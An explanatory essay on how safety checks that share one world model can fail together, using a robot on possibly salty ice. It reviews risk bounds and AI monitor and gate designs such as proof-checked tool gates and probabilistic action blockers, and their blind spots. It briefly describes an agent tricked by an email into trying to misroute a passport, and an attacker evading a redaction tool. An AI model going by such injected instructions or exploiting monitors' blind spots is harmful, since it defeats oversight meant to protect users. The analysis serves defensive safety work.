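# Correlated failures when every safety check relies on the same model of the world

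## How an agent checks each action against one model of the world

Correlated failures are failures that tend to happen together because they share a cause. For example, two smoke alarms on one fuse both go dead whenever the fuse blows. Safety checks can also fail together. An agent (a robot, or a program that chooses actions) may test each action before taking it, and go ahead only if the estimated chance of harm is very low. Any such test needs a world model, a description of how actions lead to outcomes. If all the tests use one world model and it contains an error, many of them can go wrong together, and anyone who calculates the risk of the whole run from the per-step figures may get a number that is far too low. How much this matters is a question for reliability theory, decision theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents.

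Suppose a robot has to cross a frozen lake in 1,000 steps. Before each step, it measures the thickness and temperature of the ice ahead, and an ice-strength model predicts from these measurements whether the ice will bear its weight. The robot steps if the model predicts that the ice will hold, and otherwise stays where it is and looks for another way round. The engineers built the model for fresh-water ice, and nobody has tested the lake for salt.

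Salt would matter because sea ice is a mixture of solid ice, brine and air. Timco and O'Brien (1994) give the measured flexural strength (roughly, the stress at which a bending sheet breaks) as 0.2 to 3.0 megapascals for fresh-water ice and 0.1 to 1.5 for sea ice. These ranges overlap so much that the robot could not tell from a strong patch near the shore which kind of ice it is standing on. Salt in the water would weaken the ice under all 1,000 steps, whereas a hidden crack threatens only one or a few.

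### A proposer, a checker and a fallback

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, clearly describe step-by-step checking in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014). They were considering an AI system that rewrites its own code, and they wanted a design that could use a very clever component without having to trust it.

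The agent makes one observation $o$ and then chooses one action $a$. The expected utility of that choice, $EU(o,a)$, is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1.

1. The designers supply a fallback policy, $\pi_{fb}$, which fixes a default action for every observation. "Do nothing" will often serve.
2. The proposer (Fallenstein and Soares call it the suggester) receives $o$ and returns either an error or an action $a$ together with a formal proof that
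$$EU(o,a) \ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)).$$
3. The checker (their verifier) tests the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action $a$. If it is invalid, or if the proposer returned an error, the agent takes the fallback action.

The proof has to be in a formal theory that the designers fixed in advance. A formal theory is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Fallenstein and Soares use ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as their example.

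This design is attractive because checking a proof is routine, even when finding one is very hard. All the intelligence can be in the proposer, which may be too large and strange for anyone to understand, because the designers need to trust only the small program that checks proofs by following rules. Whatever the proposer does, the agent takes either the default action or one that provably scores at least as well. So if the theorems of the theory are true, the agent never does worse than the default action, as measured by $EU$.

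The proof shows only that an action is no worse than the default, which may itself be bad. If the robot's battery is running down in the cold, knowing that stepping forward is no worse than standing still is little reassurance. Fallenstein and Soares quote Ben Goertzel's call for AI that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". The fallback and the checker are meant to keep the AI from being destructive, but designers have to hope that they picked a good enough proposer to make it beneficial.

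### What every step has in common

Strictly, the design covers a single choice, and Fallenstein and Soares call their own view "myopic". Longer runs come in through the definition of an action. An action settles what the agent does in the world and also what state the agent will be in afterwards, so carrying on with the same program is part of the action, and so is switching to a different one. To reason about the next step, the theory must be able to prove an equation of this form:

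$$EU(o,a) = P'(*)\,EU'_* + \sum_{o'} P'(o')\,EU'(o',\pi'(o')).$$

Here $P'(o')$ is the chance that the agent observes $o'$ next, $\pi'$ is the policy it will then follow, and $EU'$ is the expected utility from that point on. The starred term covers the possibility that the boundary between agent and environment breaks down, so that the agent no longer acts by observing and choosing. This would happen, for example, if a passer-by opened the robot's casing and rewired it.

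An agent that keeps the same design throughout relies on the same formal theory and the same function $EU$ at every step. If the theory's axioms were contradictory, anything could be proved from them, and the checker would let any action through. (Whether an agent can prove that it should trust a successor's proofs is a separate problem, the Löbian obstacle.) The paper says that $EU$ "contains essentially all of our agent's model of the environment". The agent never needs to compute $EU$ for a particular action. It has only a definition of the function in the language of set theory, and its proofs use that definition. The agent can hand over to a successor with a new function $EU'$, but the equation above ties $EU'$ to $EU$, and the proof that licenses the hand-over is about $EU$.

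A valid proof about $EU$ establishes a fact about a mathematical function, but it doesn't show that the function fits the world. In the robot's case, the definition of $EU$ would contain the strength formula for fresh-water ice. A proof may correctly derive from that formula that stepping onto the next patch is at least as good as standing still. The proof would still be valid on a salt lake, where the formula is wrong. A second checker, built by a different team on different hardware, would catch a mistake in the first checker's work but not the error about salt, since both would start from the same definition.

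The design allows for uncertainty about the environment. Fallenstein and Soares allow a probability distribution over different environments, so the engineers could give salt ice a weight of, say, one in fifty and build this into $EU$. The starred term makes a similar allowance. But the weights are also part of the model, so a wrong weight would affect every proof just as a wrong formula would. If the engineers never thought of salt, the model's possibilities do not include the true lake, which statisticians call misspecification.

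Fallenstein and Soares grant that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, and they chose it because it suits reasoning about source code. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) nevertheless proposes a similar gate for AI agents that book hotels and spend money. A program called the Airlock sits between an agent and its tools. Each request to a tool must come with a proof, written in the proof language Lean, that the request keeps to a contract. The Airlock constructs the statement to be proved from the contract, models of what the tools do and what the agent can see. If the proof fails, the request does not run and the agent receives the reason as an error message. The contract's clauses must hold at every instant, with no comparison to a default.

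The running example is a family's trip. The contract caps spending at 2,000 euros including fees, allows only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and allows the passport to be sent only to the designated consulate. When an email tells the agent to send the passport elsewhere, the agent tries to comply, but the Airlock blocks the action because the statement to be proved is false. A strength of such designs is that this check works without detecting that the email is a trick, whether the agent is gullible or hostile.

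The guarantee covers every case "allowed by its model", and Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on trusting the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the tools' descriptions of the world. They also examine when keeping the contract ensures safety in the world. According to one of the descriptions, a hotel can charge no more than the amount in the booking. Suppose this is false in a city where hotels add a tax at the desk. Every proof about the budget would still be valid, but every booking in that city would cost more than its proof allowed for. The hotel ratings carry a similar risk. An AI model with a fixed prompt rates each hotel, the Airlock records the verdict, and the contract treats the verdict as true. One wrongly favorable rating would clear the same hotel for all three nights.

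### Checks that return a probability

A checker can't be expected to prove outright that a step is safe when it involves ice, or most other things outside a computer. It can instead give an upper bound $\varepsilon$ on the probability that the step fails. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a family of designs that would carry quantitative guarantees, which may be probabilistic. The designs have a world model, a specification of which states of the world are unacceptable, and a verifier that compares the two.

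Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, study a check that rejects an action when the bound on its probability of harm is too high. In a simple case, where the agent is in state $s$ and considers action $a$, they show how the probability can come out of a theory $\tau$ of how the world works. Leaving out the reward term, which plays no part here, it is

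$$P(\text{harm} \mid s,a,\tau) = \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,P(\text{harm} \mid s').$$

The theory gives the chance of each possible next state $s'$, the specification gives the chance that this state counts as harmful, and the sum combines them. For the robot there are in effect two next states: the ice holds, which is harmless, or it breaks, which is certain harm. The estimated chance of harm is therefore the theory's probability that the ice breaks, and a good specification of harm cannot correct that probability if it is wrong. Bengio and colleagues weigh many theories against the data instead of relying on one, and their bounds require that the true theory had some weight from the start.

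Several proposals use thresholds of this kind. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a guardrail called Scientist AI, which estimates the probability that another system's action will lead to harm and raises a warning above a set level, so that the action can be blocked. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) measures harm relative to abstaining. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm) by a threshold $\alpha$ or more. If the system takes actions as well as answering, it also needs a fallback policy, a conservative default action to use when the proposed one looks riskier. The paper sets a separate limit on the remaining risk of the whole run, because the total risk can become large over many releases even if each one stays below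 $\alpha$.

### From one step to the whole crossing

The number of steps over which the designers want safety is the horizon, $T$. Write $p_t$ for the probability that step $t$ fails. Two rules turn the per-step figures into a figure for the run. The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, is

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T,$$

and the product rule is

$$P(\text{no failure}) = (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

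The union bound holds regardless of how the failures are related, while the product rule is exact if the steps fail independently. For ten steps that each have a 1 per cent chance of failure, the union bound puts the chance of at least one failure at no more than 10 per cent, and the product rule puts it at about 9.6 per cent.

Engineers who plan paths for robots use both rules. *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) calls them the additive and the multiplicative approach, and its planner, p-Chekov, uses the additive one. In *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation*, Patil and Tanaka (2021) also give the exact expression that the product rule replaces, a product in which each factor is the chance that a step is safe given that all the earlier steps were safe. They point out that collisions at different moments of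 one journey generally depend on one another, and that a planner that treats them as independent may overstate or understate the risk.

### What the checker's number is conditional on

In the designs above, the $p_t$ used by these rules come from the world model, so they are probabilities conditional on that model being right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives the example of a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the chance of catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound, because a report cannot fully allow for the possibility that it is mistaken.

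Applied to a safety check, their distinction gives two quantities. The model-conditional probability of failure at a step, $P(F_t \mid M)$, is the chance that the step fails given that the world model is right ($M$). The unconditional probability, $P(F_t)$, also counts the possibility that the model is wrong. The two are related by

$$P(F_t) = P(F_t \mid M)\,P(M) + P(F_t \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M).$$

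In Ord and colleagues' example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The unconditional probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report. Similarly, a proof that harm is impossible shows that $P(F_t \mid M) = 0$, but $P(F_t)$ can still be greater than zero.

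Ord and colleagues call a model adequate, even if it is imperfect, when it predicts the relevant features of a system as precisely as the purpose requires. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many purposes, but not for predicting the orbits of electrons. In their account, a sound argument needs an adequate background theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. A proof checker is an excellent defence against calculation errors, which they show are common, but it gives no protection against an inadequate model.

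When the robot's checker passes a step with a bound of $\varepsilon$, the bound is model-conditional, meaning that it limits the chance that the ice breaks, assuming the lake is fresh. To get the unconditional figure, the engineers would also need the chance that the lake is salt and the chance that salt ice breaks at that spot, and the robot's instruments measure neither. The sum of the 1,000 bounds is also model-conditional, since it limits the chance of falling through at some point in the crossing under the same assumption.

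## The view that per-step guarantees can be added up whatever their correlation

The robot's 1,000 steps all rely on one ice model, so their failures are likely to be correlated. On one view, this is no reason to distrust the sum of the per-step figures, because the union bound holds under any correlation as long as each figure is a true upper limit for its own step. And when a single failure ends the run, a shared cause often makes the total risk lower than it would be if the steps were independent.

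### Why the sum does not need independence

The proof of the union bound is short. Let $Z_t$ be 1 if step $t$ fails and 0 if it doesn't, and let $N = Z_1 + \dots + Z_T$ be the number of failures in a run. The average value of $Z_t$ is $p_t$. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages even when the terms are related, so the expected number of failures is

$$E[N] = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T.$$

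Every run with at least one failure has $N \ge 1$, and $N$ is never negative. The chance of at least one failure therefore can't exceed the average of $N$:

$$P(N \ge 1) \le E[N] = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T.$$

The proof never multiplies one probability by another, which is where independence would come in.

Suppose a million robots each cross a separate lake in 1,000 steps, and each step has a one in a million chance of landing on ice that would break. On average, the million routes contain 1,000 bad patches in total. Correlation can bunch these patches onto fewer routes, but it doesn't change their average number. If the 1,000 patches are all on different routes, 1,000 robots fall through, a risk of one in a thousand per robot, which is exactly what the union bound gives. If they are all on one route, only one robot falls through, and the bound is a thousand times too high.

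Engineers often start from the total risk they can accept and divide it among the steps. If they will tolerate a 1 per cent chance of losing the robot over 1,000 steps, they can allow each step 0.001 per cent. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction. Only the sum of the shares matters, so the engineers could allow more risk in the middle of the lake and less near the shore.

### Multiplying, if each guarantee holds given survival so far

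The product rule also survives without independence, but it needs a stronger kind of guarantee. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, proves both rules in a single theorem. Write $S_{t-1}$ for the event that the first $t-1$ steps all went well. The exact expression that Patil and Tanaka give comes from the chain rule of probability, which holds for any events:

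$$P(\text{no failure}) = P(\text{not } F_1)\,P(\text{not } F_2 \mid S_1)\cdots P(\text{not } F_T \mid S_{T-1}).$$

Now suppose that each step's guarantee is conditional on survival, so that $P(F_t \mid S_{t-1}) \le \varepsilon_t$. Each factor is then at least $1-\varepsilon_t$, and

$$P(\text{no failure}) \ge (1-\varepsilon_1)(1-\varepsilon_2)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_T).$$

A guarantee about each step taken by itself is not enough for the product rule. Suppose a robot has to cross ten patches, and a survey has shown that exactly one, equally likely to be any of them, has a crack that will give way. The robot is certain to fall through. The union bound adds the ten risks of 10 per cent and correctly gives 100 per cent. The product rule multiplies the ten 90 per cent chances of safety and puts the risk at only about 65 per cent. It goes wrong because the risk grows as the robot advances. After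 nine safe patches the tenth is sure to break, so the 10 per cent limit no longer holds.

A checker that runs just before each step is well placed to give the stronger guarantee because it can use everything that has happened so far. If its limit on the probability of failure holds after every possible history of safe steps, it also holds for the average of that probability over those histories, which is $P(F_t \mid S_{t-1})$.

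When the total risk is small, the sum and the product rule give nearly the same result. For 1,000 steps at one in a million each, the sum is 0.1 per cent and the product rule gives 0.09995 per cent. At one in a thousand each, the sum is 100 per cent, which is useless as a bound, while the product rule gives 63 per cent.

### A shared cause helps a chain and hurts a set of backups

Engineers usually treat correlated failures as bad news. They are right to do so for backups, but a run of steps is different because one failure is enough to end it. For example, two events that each happen 5 per cent of the time could be the breaking of two patches of ice that the robot must cross, where either break would be fatal, or the failure of two rescue beacons, where trouble comes only if both fail.

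Let $q$ be the chance that both events happen. The chance that at least one happens is $p_1 + p_2 - q$, since adding $p_1$ and $p_2$ counts the overlap twice. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two failures, then

$$q = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Li works this out with $\rho = 0.298$, the average correlation in an experiment described below. The overlap is $0.0025 + 0.298 \times 0.0475$, or about 0.0167. The table compares this overlap with three other cases.

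| How the two failures are related | At least one fails (the ice) | Both fail (the beacons) |
|---|---|---|
| Never together | 10% | 0% |
| Independent | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Correlation of 0.298 | 8.33% | 1.67% |
| Always together | 5% | 5% |

Each row adds up to 10 per cent, so if correlation lowers the figure in one column, it raises the other by the same amount. With Li's figure, the danger from the ice is about 15 per cent lower than it would be under independence, but the danger from the beacons is 6.7 times as large.

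For more than two steps, a single correlation no longer describes how the failures are related. Esary, Proschan and Walkup (1966), in *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application*, a research report for Boeing, defined a stronger kind of positive dependence, and they developed it further in *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967). Random variables $T_1,\dots,T_n$ are associated if

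$$\operatorname{Cov}\big(f(T_1,\dots,T_n),\,g(T_1,\dots,T_n)\big) \ge 0$$

for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ that never decrease when one of their arguments increases. Applied to the failure indicators $Z_t$, this means that any two scores of how badly a run went, if neither ever improves because of an extra failure, tend to be high in the same runs.

For associated failures, Esary and colleagues proved two inequalities:

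$$P(\text{all fail}) \ge p_1p_2\cdots p_T, \qquad P(\text{none fail}) \ge (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

The inequality for "all fail" follows from setting $f = Z_1$ and $g = Z_2Z_3\cdots Z_T$. Neither function can decrease when a failure is added, so their covariance is at least zero and $E[Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T] \ge p_1\,E[Z_2\cdots Z_T]$. Repeating this for $Z_2$, $Z_3$ and so on gives the product of the $p_t$ as a lower bound. The inequality for "none fail" follows by applying the same argument to $1-Z_t$, because reversing the sign of every variable preserves association. Li calls the pair of results "dependence duality". When failures are positively associated, the product rule underestimates both the chance that every step in a chain succeeds and the chance that every backup fails.

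A shared cause often makes failures associated. Esary and colleagues showed that independent variables are associated, and that non-decreasing functions of associated variables are too. Suppose the whole lake has one salt level, each patch has its own flaws, and the salt level and flaws are all independent. If more salt or a worse flaw never makes a bad patch sound, each $Z_t$ is a non-decreasing function of independent variables, so the failures are associated. Adding or multiplying the per-step risks then overstates the danger of the crossing, provided that each $p_t$ already allows for the chance of salt. Each patch that holds is also slight evidence that the lake is fresh, so the next step is a little safer than its $p_t$.

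In the hidden crack example, each safe patch made the rest more likely to be dangerous. Joag-Dev and Proschan study this opposite kind of dependence, for which the product inequalities reverse, in *Negative Association of Random Variables with Applications*. One of their applications is sampling without replacement. The union bound still holds in such cases, which is the main argument for preferring it when nobody knows how the failures are related.

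Many real systems combine chains with backups, and Esary and colleagues studied these. Consider a system that needs at least two of its three components to work. It works as long as each of the three possible pairs of components has at least one working member. If each component works with probability 0.9, independently of the others, a pair meets this condition with probability 0.99. Multiplying across the three pairs gives 0.970, slightly below the true reliability of 0.972. The estimate is conservative because the pairs share components and are therefore associated. But the 0.99 for each pair depends on its two components failing independently. If they always failed together, it would drop to 0.9. Their report extended this way of estimating reliability to components that break down and are repaired, as long as the components' performance over time is associated.

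### Pairwise correlations do not settle the total

An engineer who finds the union bound too cautious might measure how often each pair of steps fails together and correct the sum accordingly. This gives the exact answer for two steps, but Li shows that it can't for three or more, even if the measurements are perfect.

His example has three steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, and each pair fails together 27 per cent of the time (a correlation of 0.08). Two quite different worlds fit these figures:

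| Number of steps that fail | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |
| At least one | 73% | 96% |

Independent steps would give 87.5 per cent, between the two. In World B, every pair of failures is positively correlated, but the total risk is higher than under independence. Positive correlation between pairs is therefore not enough to make the product rule safe. Association is a stronger condition, which World B does not meet.

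Li points out that for three or more steps, subtracting every pairwise overlap from the sum gives a lower limit on the total risk, so it would be a mistake to use the result as a safety guarantee. Here the subtraction gives $1.5 - 3 \times 0.27 = 0.69$, which is too low in both worlds. If three steps always failed together, it would give a total risk of zero.

A correction that does work uses only some of the overlaps. Draw the steps as points and join them with lines so that exactly one path links any two points, which takes $T-1$ lines. This is called a spanning tree. Then

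$$P(\text{at least one failure}) \le \sum_t p_t - \sum_{(i,j)\ \text{in the tree}} q_{ij},$$

where $q_{ij}$ is the chance that steps $i$ and $j$ both fail. To see why, add the steps one at a time, working outwards along the tree. Each new step contributes at most the part of its risk that does not overlap with the neighbour already counted. In the example, the bound is $1.5 - 2 \times 0.27 = 0.96$, which is the true figure for World B. No better upper limit is possible from the same information.

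### How much caution the sum costs

Li also measured how far the sum overstates the risk in a working system, though one with only two stages. A language model first classifies network traffic as normal activity or one of four kinds of attack, then identifies the variant of the attack. At each stage it returns a set of possible labels. Li calibrated the sets on sample data so that each stage would leave out the true label at most 5 per cent of the time. By the union bound, the chance that at least one stage leaves it out is then at most 10 per cent.

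Across six open models and two datasets, the actual total miss rate averaged 7.3 per cent. On the dataset of denial-of-service attacks, the two stages' failures were almost uncorrelated (0.013 on average), and the total ranged from 8.7 to 10.6 per cent. On the dataset of probing attacks, the average correlation was 0.58 and the total ranged from 3.8 to 6.6 per cent, partly because the individual stages also missed less often than their limits allowed. Li attributes the one result above 10 per cent to chance in the calibration sample. The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration samples, so a particular system can exceed the guaranteed rate.

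Using correlation to certify a lower failure limit than the sum takes a lot of data. To be 95 per cent sure of seeing at least one joint failure, an auditor needs about $3/q$ runs, where $q$ is the probability of a joint failure in each run. For Li's twelve combinations of model and dataset, that came to between 102 and 2,966 runs. With audits of 397 and 109 runs on the two datasets, the best limit he could certify averaged 12.4 per cent, worse than the 10 per cent he got by adding the per-step guarantees, which required no audit. With 3,500 and 1,376 runs, it fell to 8.6 per cent. If a robot's steps each fail one time in a million, no pair of steps can fail together more often than that, so an auditor would need to watch at least about three million crossings. In such cases, the sum is often the only practical guarantee.

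Li also tested whether the stages failed together because they used the same model, by pairing each model's first stage with every other model's second stage. On the probing data, the correlation was 0.509 for different models and 0.513 for the same model, and it vanished when he shuffled the samples. This is probably because some traffic is hard for every model. But all six had been trained for the task on the same data, so the test can't rule out errors that they all learned from it.

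### Bounding an agent's risk over a whole run

The union bound covers harm that happens if any one of several things goes wrong. Harm often requires several things at once, such as a file that contains secrets and a redaction tool that misses them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to such cases. The paper's monitor, like the Airlock, stands between an AI agent and its tools. Before each action that could break a security policy, the monitor computes an upper limit on the probability of a violation given everything the agent has done so far, and blocks the action if the limit is above a threshold.

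In one worked example, an employee asks an agent to redact file A, join the result to file B and send everything to an outside company. A classifier gives file A a 90 per cent chance of containing sensitive data and file B a 20 per cent chance. The redaction tool fails 10 per cent of the time. Sensitive data leaks if file A contains it and redaction fails, or if file B contains it.

If these three facts are independent, the chance of a leak is 27.2 per cent. But the tool might fail on the kind of data that file A contains, which would raise the probability of a leak from A from 9 to 10 per cent. The leak from A might also occur only when B is clean, so that the two risks add up with no overlap. The worst-case chance of a leak is therefore $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$, or 30 per cent. A company that blocks emails with a risk of 30 per cent or more would block this one if it used the worst-case figure,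 but send it if it assumed independence.

Assuming independence can produce a much larger error when an agent repeats a precaution. Suppose a redaction tool fails on 10 per cent of files, and the agent runs it twice on the same file, with the second run as a backup. Multiplying the failure rates gives a 1 per cent chance that both runs fail. But a tool that misses a phone number the first time will probably miss it again, so the true figure could still be 10 per cent.

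To find the worst case in general, Solko-Breslin and colleagues list every possible state of the world, where a state $x$ specifies which facts are true. They treat the probability of each state, $\mu(x)$, as an unknown and solve

$$\text{maximise} \sum_{x\,:\,\text{leak}} \mu(x)$$

subject to a few conditions. The probabilities must be non-negative and add up to 1. They must match the known figures for the individual facts, such as the 90 per cent for file A. States that contradict the rules get probability zero, for example a state in which a copy of a sensitive file is clean. Both the target and the conditions are linear in $\mu$, so this is a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem. Its solution is the highest risk that any joint distribution could produce, and it needs no assumption about correlation. If the designers do know that certain facts are independent, or are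 positively or negatively correlated, they can add that as a further condition.

The problem is hard because $n$ facts have $2^n$ possible states, which is about a trillion for 40 facts. A semidefinite relaxation is an easier problem that keeps track only of the probability of each fact and each pair of facts. These probabilities form a table, or matrix, $M$, which has 861 distinct entries for 40 facts. $M$ must be positive semidefinite, meaning that $w^\top M w \ge 0$ for every list of weights $w$. Any table that comes from an actual probability distribution meets this condition, because $w^\top M w$ is then the average of a square.

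The relaxation is sound because every real joint distribution produces a table that meets the conditions, so the maximum over all permitted tables is never lower than the maximum over real distributions. It can be higher, because some tables may meet the conditions even though no distribution could produce them.

Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the method on 197 runs from Intercode, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and 377 from ATBench, a collection of agent runs with tools. They used thresholds of 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The relaxation blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was over the threshold, and at most 1.7 per cent of its blocks were unnecessary, on ATBench with the 80 per cent threshold. A simulation that assumed independence caught only 60 to 70 per cent of the risky actions on Intercode and 79 to 92 per cent on ATBench. The relaxation took about 0.2 seconds per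 run on Intercode and 0.3 on ATBench, compared with 1 and 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier system that also allows for correlation. On a third benchmark, about leaks in cryptographic software, the relaxation took 1.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Praline.

These results show that the relaxation closely tracks the worst case, but they don't measure how many real leaks it would prevent. The failure rates for the two agent benchmarks were randomly generated. The evaluation also defined a risky action by its worst-case probability, a standard that a method assuming independence was bound to fail. It left out tasks with more than 12 facts and rules in total because the exact answer required too much computation.

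Another of their experiments fits the duality result. They specified that all the input files in Intercode were positively correlated and that the redaction failures were independent, and gave the relaxation this information. A leak from any one file is enough to break the policy, so correlation between the files lowers the true worst case. At the 20 per cent threshold, about 39 per cent of the independent simulation's blocks were now unnecessary, compared with under 2 per cent of the relaxation's.

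An upper limit on risk that allows for every possible correlation grows looser over long runs. Solko-Breslin and colleagues warn that it can reach 100 per cent when an agent merges many inputs over many steps, even if each individual risk is tiny. Simply adding up the per-step risks has the same weakness. To keep the total fixed over ten times as many steps, designers have to make each step ten times safer.

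### Where the per-step figures come from

All these results depend on the per-step figures being sound. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest getting these figures by testing each tool on representative examples and calculating a confidence limit from the number of failures. If a tool never fails in $N$ independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about $3/N$. The robot's engineers wanted a failure rate of no more than 0.001 per cent per step, so they would need about 300,000 trials without a failure, on ice similar to what the robot will encounter.

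Test results also have to remain valid when someone is trying to defeat the tool. Solko-Breslin and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the security policy and the tools' failure rates and can influence what the agent reads, but they assume that the attacker can't change those rates. They suggest that this assumption could hold if the tools receive inputs only from trusted sources or are robust to the changes an attacker could make, but testing either condition is outside the scope of their paper. If an attacker found a way of writing account numbers that the redaction tool always missed, its failure rate on those files would be 100 per cent, but the monitor would still use 10 per cent in its calculations.

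Li similarly assumes that the traffic a system handles in use resembles the traffic used to calibrate it. The robot's limits also depend on an assumption, that the lake is fresh water, and adding up the limits does not test it.

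## The view that a shared model sets a minimum risk no check can remove

The robot's engineers can't be sure that the lake is fresh. Suppose they put the chance of salt at 1 per cent, and that on a salt lake one in a hundred patches that the checker passes would break. Together, these numbers give the crossing a minimum risk that no amount of further checking against the fresh-water model can lower.

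### Where the minimum comes from

Let $q$ now stand for the chance that the world model is wrong. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance that a step fails if the model is right, and $r$ the chance that it fails if the model is wrong. To keep the sums simple, assume that on either kind of lake the steps fail independently of one another. The product rule then works for each kind of lake separately: the robot gets across a fresh lake with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$ and a salt lake with probability $(1-r)^T$. Weighting the two cases by their chances gives the total risk:

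$$P(\text{failure}) = (1-q)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\big) + q\big(1-(1-r)^T\big).$$

Stricter checks make $\varepsilon$ smaller. As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the first term vanishes, but the second doesn't contain $\varepsilon$ and stays as it was:

$$P(\text{failure}) \to q\big(1-(1-r)^T\big).$$

This is the risk floor. The floor can never exceed $q$, but it approaches $q$ over a long run, because a robot that keeps walking on bad ice will almost certainly meet a patch that breaks. For the robot, the floor is about 0.1 per cent for a crossing of 10 steps, 0.63 per cent for 100 and 1 per cent for 1,000. If the failures on a salt lake were not independent, the floor would still be $q$ times the chance of at least one failure there.

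The checker limits the risk of falling through to one in a million per step, so the union bound gives a risk of at most 0.1 per cent for 1,000 steps. If one robot tries to cross each of 10,000 lakes, 100 of which are salt, about 10 robots will fall through on the 9,900 fresh lakes. All 100 robots on the salt lakes will probably fall through, because each has only about one chance in 23,000 of getting across. The total is about 110 robots in 10,000, or 1.1 per cent, eleven times the checker's figure.

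If the engineers then made every check a thousand times stricter, they would save the 10 robots on the fresh lakes but none of the 100 on the salt lakes. The checker's total would drop from 0.1 to 0.0001 per cent, while the true risk would drop only from 1.1 to 1.0 per cent.

The formula treats $r$ as fixed, but whether it stays fixed depends on how the engineers make the checks stricter. More accurate calculations for fresh-water ice won't help a robot on salt ice. If the engineers instead have the robot step only where the ice is twice as thick as the model requires, they also lower $r$, since thick salt ice is stronger than thin salt ice. A safety margin can therefore lower the minimum risk even if the engineers didn't consider salt when they chose it.

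### Why the checker's total is too low

The failures on salt lakes come in bunches, so it is tempting to blame correlation for the gap between 0.1 and 1.1 per cent. Repeating the sum with unconditional figures shows that correlation pulls the other way. The unconditional chance that a given step fails is

$$0.99 \times 0.000001 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000101,$$

or about one in 10,000. Adding up 1,000 of these gives 10.1 per cent, and the product rule gives 9.6 per cent. Both are far too high, about nine times the true risk.

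Along the routes across the 10,000 lakes, about 1,010 patches would break, 10 of them on fresh lakes and 1,000 on salt lakes. The product rule in effect treats these patches as scattered over all the routes, in which case about 960 robots would meet at least one. But the 1,000 patches on salt lakes lie on just 100 routes, about ten to a route, and once a robot has fallen through, the other weak patches on its route cause no further losses.

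The product rule errs in this direction for any values of $q$, $\varepsilon$ and $r$. Write $p = (1-q)\varepsilon + qr$ for the unconditional chance that a step fails. The curve $x^T$ bends upwards, so the average of two $T$-th powers is at least the $T$-th power of the average:

$$(1-q)(1-\varepsilon)^T + q(1-r)^T \ge (1-p)^T.$$

The left side is the true chance of getting across, and the right side is the product rule's estimate of it.

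The engineers' mistake was to add up risks calculated on the assumption that their model was correct, then treat the total as the risk whether or not it was correct. If each figure had allowed for the model being wrong, the total would have overstated the risk, because the figures all relied on the same model. The table gives results for other values, all with 1,000 steps.

| $\varepsilon$ | $q$ | $r$ | Sum of the checker's figures | Risk floor | True risk | Product rule with unconditional figures |
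|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 9.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 1.0% | 10.4% | 18% |
| 1 in a million | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 10.1% | 63% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.63% | 0.73% | 1.1% |
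| 1 in a million | 1% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The checker's sum is roughly right in the third and last rows. In the third, the risk on fresh ice is so large that the doubt about salt hardly adds to it. In the last, salt ice is only ten times as likely to break as fresh ice, so being wrong about the lake adds little risk. In the fifth row, the doubt about salt and the risk on fresh ice contribute about equally. In the other five rows, the doubt about salt accounts for most of the risk, and the engineers would reduce the risk far more by cutting $q$ to a tenth than by cutting $\varepsilon$ to a thousandth.

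Raising $r$ from 1 to 100 per cent hardly changes the true risk, because 1,000 steps are enough for either kind of ice to sink the robot. On very long runs, however, the risk on fresh ice keeps growing with every step while the floor stays at $q$. With the robot's figures, the two are about equal at 10,000 steps.

### The same sum for any claim that a risk is tiny

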